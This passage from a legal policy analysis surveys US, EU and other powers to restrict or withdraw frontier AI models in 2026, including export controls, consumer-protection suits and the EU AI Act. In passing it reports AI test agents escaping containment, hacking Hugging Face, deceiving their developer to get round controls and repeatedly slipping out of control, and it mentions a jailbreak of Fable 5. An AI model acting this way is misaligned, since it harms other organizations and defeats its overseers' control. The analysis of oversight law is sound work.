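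An export control on the weights would barely have affected the public, because users of a hosted model never receive them. It would have restricted foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these could include the researchers needed to fix the fault.

A lawyer could object that even an employee's access to weights is not a deemed export, because the definition covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so they look more like object code. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably still a release of technology. That seems the better view, because an employee who copies the weights can take away a working model. The exclusion would not protect anyone who sent the weights abroad, since it applies only to releases inside the United States.

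### Controlling the answers

Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as the export, an approach Rozenshtein sets out. It would not matter that the weights are never transferred, because the answers go to the user. "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer explaining how to build or use such software might therefore be technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a written exchange of technology with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, is a release. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for someone overseas, Anthropic might well need a licence for that answer.

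The letter did not take this approach. Lutnick named two models and no category of answers, and Mayer Brown observes that he identified no controlled item that the models help to develop, produce or use. The argument also would not support stopping every answer. BIS excludes information that does not meet the definition of technology, so nobody needs a licence to export a translated menu. It also excludes published information. If Amazon's technique found only vulnerabilities that were already public, as Anthropic's account suggests, much of what the model produced may have been outside the regulations.

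Export control law is also hard to apply to answers the model has not yet written. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS does not count potential access to technology as a release, and a future answer is at most potential access.

This approach would lead to better filters, because a company would have to keep dangerous answers from foreign users but could let the rest through. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were. Mayer Brown says BIS may have meant only to address offensive hacking output, not to claim authority over AI models generally. Other AI companies would prefer that reading, but the letter's wording gives it little support.

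### Controlling any use of the model

The wording best fits the broadest position, that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export attorney, calls the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that the cautious response to a dangerous jailbreak is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good reason for a government to want such a power, but it does not establish that using a model is an export.

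Commerce has a stronger legal argument based on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce part of the model, Commerce can argue that access transfers the technology a little at a time.

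The main obstacle to applying export control law to a running model is the definition of "release". Inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code, and someone using Fable 5 sees no weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release.

Harvard Law Review also uses the object-code exclusion against the distillation argument. An engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, though the work is slow and difficult, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. If sharing object code is not a release even though source code can be extracted from it, it is hard to see why access to a model should be a release because the model can be distilled. The comparison is good but imperfect, because BIS chose to exclude object code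 and has made no such choice about models, and distillation may prove more productive than reverse engineering. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so limiting how many each customer may make would address it more directly than banning access altogether.

Commerce also has to address its own past position on cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

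BIS states that Part 734 describes how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. Commerce could therefore claim that ECRA lets it control access even if the current regulations do not. But § 4817 authorizes controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so remote use would still have to qualify as one of these. Legion argues that neither ECRA nor the definition of export supports treating cloud access as a release, and on the present text its argument is stronger.

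Anthropic could also argue that Fable 5 was published. Under § 734.7, software and technology are outside the regulations once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example through a subscription open to anyone. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible. It looks weaker than the argument about release, because subscribers received answers and not a copy of the model that they could share. The two defences also conflict, since claiming that the model was published implies that users received it. Mythos 5 would not qualify, because only selected organizations could use it.

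Section 734.7, which excludes published material from export control, has a much greater effect on open-weight models. When a developer posts weights for anyone to download and share, they count as published and fall outside export control. BIS has made exceptions to this exclusion for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce firearm parts, so it could perhaps write one for dangerous weights. Until it does, an is-informed letter is of little use against open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

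### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote use. It would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines this as a foreign person's access over a network to an item under American jurisdiction, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the secretary determines that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

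Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, another supporter, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS needed new authority to do what the letter presupposes it can already do.

The inference is reasonable, but a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The debate was also mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres, though one supporter mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is closer to the Anthropic case.

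Legislators still treated remote access as a gap after the letter. On June 26, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that Commerce's BIS then issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 16.

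Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre may also need a licence if it starts using chips already on site for such a customer. The rule still regulates the hardware, while the bill would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself. If the department were confident that it could already license remote access, it could presumably have written a simpler rule.

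The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. David McCormick's Senate version had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to WTF Vote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill could also have been attached to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, but does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

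### One prompt, three people

Suppose three French citizens each ask Fable 5 to find the flaws in the same code, and the model replies with a fix and a working attack program. The first is in Paris, the second is a student in Boston on a temporary visa, and the third is an engineer at Anthropic's US offices, also on a temporary visa, whose job involves handling the model's weights.

| Person | If the law controls only weights | If it controls dangerous answers | If it controls any use |
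|---|---|---|---|
| User in Paris | No licence, because the weights stay on the server | Perhaps a licence for the attack program | Licence, whatever the question |
| Student in Boston | No licence, for the same reason | Perhaps a licence for the attack program | Licence, whatever the question |
| Engineer with the weights | Licence to handle the weights, whatever she asks | Perhaps a licence for the attack program | Licence, whatever the question |

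Only the last column matches the letter. The licence requirement would disappear if the student or the engineer became a permanent resident, even if the model and its answer stayed the same. An American colleague would never have needed a licence. France is not on the list in § 744.22, so under that provision Commerce would have to show a risk that an agency of a listed country would benefit.

The legal case is strongest against the engineer, whom Anthropic knows and employs, and who may be able to repair the fault. It is much weaker against the unknown user in Paris, whom the government is more likely to be worried about.

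### A fast instrument that sorts by nationality

The instrument's main advantage is speed. Lutnick's letter went out the day after Amazon's warning. Secrecy can also help, because it lets officials act on a jailbreak without revealing how it works. A letter to one company also leaves every other developer's service running.

Secrecy and selectivity also cause problems. Just Security warns that private directives leave the industry and the public unsure what threat the government is addressing. Other developers cannot tell whether their models are next. As a more even-handed alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. That would take longer, but every developer would know where the threshold was.

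The more fundamental weakness is that nationality is a poor indicator of danger. By its terms, the letter let an American criminal use Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital's security team. The nationality rule was also hard to apply to an online service. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that companies do not ask for users' nationality at sign-up, that users can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network, and that nothing in the letter stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, companies and public bodies in allied countries had no contractual remedy for losing access.

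The administration had already started work on a test based on how dangerous a model is. The June 2 executive order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for closer attention. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* judges that this benchmark was almost certainly unfinished when the letter went out ten days later. Lutnick soon stopped relying on nationality for Mythos 5. His June 26 letter also covered the approved organizations' foreign employees, so access now depended on where a person worked.

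## Other United States powers and the missing emergency procedure

Besides export controls, American officials could try to use other general powers against a dangerous model. Some depend on a foreign threat, and the rest on a war, a government contract or a breach of consumer law. Harvard Law Review compared export controls with sanctions and described a "checkerboard of authority" in which no single set of rules squarely supports the June order. The wider set of powers has the same problem, and most of them work poorly when the model belongs to an American company and officials have only hours to act.

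### Powers against foreign threats

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then freeze foreign property and forbid dealings in anything in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Both steps can take effect the day he signs them.

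IEEPA reaches further than export control law in some respects, as Harvard Law Review points out. It covers transactions, so the government would not have to argue that using a model is an export. The Treasury's sanctions office already forbids companies to provide certain cloud-based services to Russia. In the same way, the president could probably stop a named Russian organization from using Claude, but he would struggle to withdraw the model from Americans because their use of it usually involves no foreign interest.

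ECRA's section on emerging technology borrows IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, such as books, films and news. In 2020 President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Judge Carl Nichols of the federal district court in Washington blocked the app's removal from app stores hours before it was due to start, because TikTok's users exchange informational materials and personal messages. The ruling would be a useful precedent for a developer challenging a sanctions order, although a court might treat a chatbot differently because it writes its own answers instead of passing on other people's videos.

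Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets the Commerce Department block communications technology supplied to Americans by companies tied to a foreign adversary. The department's ordinary procedure gives the supplier 30 days to respond and the department 180 days to decide. Commerce used this procedure in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and gave existing customers about a hundred days before updates stopped. The order could therefore be used against a dangerous model that a Chinese laboratory sells in the United States. It is poorly suited to an American model because, as Harvard Law Review notes, it targets imports and requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries.

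### Powers over defence supplies

A supply-chain-risk designation is a purchasing decision. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. To do so, he must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A related statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers purchases across the executive branch.

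The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in early 2026 did not stop the company from releasing Fable 5 to the public in June. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had temporarily blocked the designation, finding that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under § 4713, which the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

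The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, he could allocate a cloud company's chips to defence work and leave none for a dangerous model. But that would use a law meant to get things produced to create a shortage, and the developer could move the model to another company's machines. The act's power to demand information is more relevant to safety. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report on the training and testing of powerful models, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Axios reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits the company wanted.

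### The wartime power over networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to switch off networks. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, and the government must compensate the owner. A separate clause, which covers radio stations and other devices that emit radio waves, requires only a national emergency. President Roosevelt used the section during the Second World War, but no president has used it to close part of the internet.

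To use this power against a model, the government would have to argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The act's definition includes equipment and services incidental to transmitting messages, but a server that runs a model does much more than transmit. Even if a court accepted the argument, closing the site or its connections would cut off every other customer there. That might be tolerable if an escaped system were attacking the electricity grid, but it would be out of all proportion to a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported.

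### Consumer protection and public nuisance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an American developer even when there is no foreign threat or war. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. When the commission believes a company is breaking the law or about to break it, it can ask a federal court for a temporary order.

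The FTC has already made companies give up AI systems. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled after investigations, so neither case shows that the FTC could stop a model immediately. A sudden jailbreak would be harder to bring under Section 5, particularly if the developer had warned customers that its safeguards could fail.

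State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and have been more active against frontier developers. On August 4, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI a letter about the attack on Hugging Face. They complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated, and asked the company to stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

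Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and on September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had said that training of its most capable models remained paused after an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a security gap. An injunction would have prevented OpenAI from deciding on its own to resume that training.

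Florida relied heavily on warnings by OpenAI's leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that the motion quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can control them. Using these warnings spares the state from proving technical facts that only the company knows. But a general warning about future systems is weak evidence that a particular model needs to be stopped now.

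The Florida case also shows that a temporary injunction can be slow and narrow. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The state law behind the motion allows injunctions "effective throughout the state", and the Florida Attorney General's complaint lists San Francisco as OpenAI's principal place of business. A Florida judge could more easily order OpenAI to block minors in Miami than supervise its training runs in California or Texas.

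California is better placed to control what OpenAI does at its headquarters. The state's Attorney General brought the November suit under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Under the first, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents break into other organizations' systems. Under the second, it alleges that the unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The nuisance claim could support an order about a model that the public has never used, which is an advantage over most of the federal powers.

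The suit also shows how long it takes to gather evidence. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. California's Attorney General complains that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted correspondence. OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. A spokesman described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state wins, it could obtain injunctions, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

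Other plaintiffs want broader orders. In October, eight states asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, Hindustan Times reports. A group of nonprofits then sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to halt development of the most advanced models. To grant the states' request, a judge would need a test of whether a model's values were acceptable. Researchers have not agreed on one, so the judge would be writing safety standards while enforcing consumer law.

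| Power | What triggers it | How fast | Can it stop an American company's model? | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Same day | Perhaps for foreign users, hardly for Americans | Exemption for informational materials |
| Executive Order 13873 | Risky technology from a foreign adversary | Usually months | No, unless an adversary's company is involved | Covers imports |
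| Supply-chain-risk designation | Risk that an adversary will subvert government systems | Days if urgent | No, it only ends government purchases | Other customers keep access |
| Defense Production Act | National defence need | Days | Only indirectly, by diverting its chips | Meant to increase supply |
| Communications Act, § 706 | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Same day | Perhaps, by closing a site or network | Cuts off unrelated users |
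| FTC action | Unfair or deceptive practice | Days for a temporary order, often years for a full case | Yes, with a court order | Needs proof of consumer harm or deception |
| State attorney general's suit | Breach of consumer law or public nuisance | Days at best, often months | Yes, with a court order | Company holds the evidence; order may stop at the state line |

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

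The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 did not fill these gaps. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. Perez quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order's only firm enforcement provision directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which can punish an attack but does not create a procedure for stopping one.

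Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using other laws, so the June 12 letter did not violate it. A company can therefore lawfully decline voluntary testing and still later receive a binding order under a law unrelated to testing. Kessler strongly implied this to Congress when he mentioned the tools available against companies that do not follow the process.

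The White House accord of September 29 is an even weaker basis for an emergency order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it covers internal controls and outside auditors and is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found a dangerous fault, the accord would give no official the power to act on it.

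Developers disagree about whether the government should have such a power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, which would give officials better evidence but no new means of acting on it. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The same month, Amodei called for a blocking power modelled on aviation regulation, which would also let the government reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

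### What the state AI laws require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not let any official stop a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers of covered models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports but cannot order the developer to act on them. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The only injunctions the act mentions are for whistleblowers who face retaliation.

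SB 53's definitions are also narrow enough that the Hugging Face attack may not have been a reportable incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The best remaining argument for treating the attack as reportable is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, but it would still have to prove the greater risk.

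SB 53 could indirectly lead to a shutdown. If a large developer promised in its published framework to halt a model in certain circumstances and failed to do so, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But developers write their own frameworks, and the act does not require them to include such a promise. A successful suit would also result in a fine rather than an order to turn the model off.

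New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that the act would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The faster deadline would help officials learn of a problem, but a developer that reports an incident does not have to stop the model. OpenAI's plan, as Khan reproduces it, groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as sharing common requirements. Perez concludes that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. On that reading, New York, Illinois and California all lack this power. California's own expert panel recommended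 in November that the state add a shutdown power, according to CalMatters.

### Are the existing powers enough?

The practical case for the existing powers is that they have produced results. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving a letter whose legal basis was doubtful. OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request and paused training without an order. Large developers need government goodwill, chips and customers, so an official can often get a model restricted while the law is still unsettled. A developer that resists can still be sued, and judges can adapt nuisance law to dangers that legislators did not foresee.

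Giving the government more power also carries risks. The administration that issued the June order was already in a legal fight with its target. A permanent power to shut down models would be open to the same suspicion about motives, and a badly written one could do more damage than a strained use of export law. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal testing methods exist, neither system will work in the meantime.

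However, using a law written for another purpose changes what officials look for and what they can order, and the resulting remedies may not fix the model. Officials treated a jailbreak as a matter of foreign military intelligence, so the June order excluded people by nationality. Consumer law treats unsafe testing partly as a matter of misleading statements, and its remedies include fines and lost profits. Treating Anthropic's refusal to drop its contract terms as a supply-chain risk led to a purchasing ban.

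If a court accepted the stretched reading that a server running a model is a facility for wire communication, a later president could use the same reading against other online services in wartime. If the court rejected it, the government might lose its order while the danger continued. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so officials cannot assume that judges will read emergency laws broadly.

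The objection is strongest when the danger is inside the United States and the company refuses to cooperate. Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model on American servers, its agents begin attacking a hospital, and the company insists it has the problem under control. No foreign user or supplier is involved, and there is no war. The FTC or a state attorney general could ask a judge for a temporary order, but the best evidence would be in the company's logs. The hospital could try to block the attack itself, as Hugging Face did. In the hours before a judge ruled, none of the powers in the table would clearly let an official order the developer to stop.

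Pressure to fill this gap grew after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. If Congress used that definition, the authority would not cover the hospital case or the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

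## Withdrawal powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asia

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that expressly lets officials ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. They need no foreign threat, war or breach of consumer law to do so. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, and the EU had not used it by early December. British ministers would have to rely on general emergency and regulatory powers, while China, South Korea and Vietnam have suspension rules that vary widely in strength. Italy used data protection law to act faster than any of them.

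### The European procedure, step by step

The *EU AI Act* distinguishes general-purpose models from systems. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act.

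The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

A case can begin with an alert under Article 90. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission does not have to follow the alert and can act without one.

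The next step is usually a request for information. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the request must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company.

If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so under Article 92. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let evaluators ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports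 that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft because companies could not contest the terms of access before complying.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may then request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the basic duties on general-purpose models, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
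- a restriction on supplying the model, its withdrawal or its recall.

Only the second item requires an earlier evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a new filter than to request the model's removal. A court would probably correct this by applying proportionality, the general principle of EU law that an authority must choose the least burdensome measure that works.

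The Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from those who already have it or disabling it for them. Both definitions refer to systems, although Article 93 applies them to models. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model, because users never hold a copy. A recall of open weights would not reach the copies that people have saved.

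Article 93 also lets a company avoid an order. If the company offers during the structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If the Commission published its decision, the agreement would be more transparent than the undisclosed commitments behind the return of Fable 5.

The Commission enforces all this with fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules, withholding information or access, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. This part of the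 Act does not let officials disconnect the servers themselves.

### Interim measures within days

The Act allows quick withdrawal, though not very clearly. Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. Under that regulation, an authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the authority can skip that period if it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards.

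The procedural rules are more explicit, and Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before any full investigation. The rules entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They set no minimum notice for an interim order, so on paper the Commission could issue one within days.

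However, danger alone is not enough for the Commission to order a model offline. If it had received Amazon's report on Fable 5 and wanted the model withdrawn, it would have needed to show that Anthropic had apparently broken a duty, for example by failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A developer that tested thoroughly and reported promptly might have a dangerous model without having broken any duty.

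A court might also find Article 5(3) invalid. The Act authorized the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that an emergency ban is a new power, which only the EU's legislators can create. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, supports that argument because its legislators put interim measures in the statute. It also requires each order to have a fixed period, and Article 5(3) does not.

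The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows withdrawal and that Article 5(3) only describes how to use that power urgently. That defence seems reasonable, and it would also let the Commission fine a company for ignoring an interim order. If the order is instead a separate kind of measure, Article 101 does not clearly provide a fine for ignoring it.

Limited knowledge of the models may slow the Commission more than the law does. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Evaluating the model would take longer. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission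 Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said advanced models are increasingly hard to assess and that assessing them takes expertise and enough time. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments.

### Enforcement since August 2

The Commission began requesting information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The later date may be when the requests became public, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the subject on LinkedIn that weekend. She later told reporters that about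 ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty on copyright. The recipients included Chinese companies.

In October the AI Office began examining the incidents in which agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the office found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, any effect on the EU and the changes they had made since. The scientific panel contributed questions, but the Commission's account mentions no formal alert under Article 90.

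On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission was therefore still on the second of the Act's four steps more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

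Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers these incidents. A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

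The text better supports the second argument, because Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The official's argument is harder to defend, because a model that breaks into a company's servers has affected the market even if no one has put it on the market. The exemption is also weaker if the model being tested is already on sale.

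Even if the Commission wins, withdrawing a model that nobody outside the company can use would achieve nothing. To stop dangerous tests of an unreleased model, the Commission would have to request risk mitigation, which requires an evaluation first. If an American developer's test agents attacked a hospital, European officials would have more legal authority than American officials, but they might not be able to use it in time.

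### The national route for AI systems

National market surveillance authorities, which remove unsafe products from sale, oversee many finished AI systems. Their procedure under Article 79 has fixed deadlines.

An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline. The deadline can be at most 15 working days away, or sooner if the EU law for that type of product sets a shorter limit. If the company misses the deadline, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states.

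The Commission and the other countries then have three months to object. If none objects, the Act treats the measure as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. Otherwise, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide. For practices that the Act bans, such as certain manipulative systems, the periods are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. Article 82 lets national authorities act against high-risk systems that are dangerous despite complying with every rule. The interim rules for models do not give the Commission this power.

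The national route would rarely apply to a developer's own chatbot. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities could use Article 79 against a hospital's diagnostic tool built on someone else's model, while the AI Office would normally handle ChatGPT.

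### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European privacy regulators could stop a chatbot before the AI Act existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets them temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A hosted chatbot processes its users' data whenever they type something, so a ban on processing amounts to an order to close the service.

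Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on March 30, 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data and had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also complained that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. The order covered the data of people in Italy and took effect immediately, before OpenAI had answered the allegations. OpenAI blocked access from the country.

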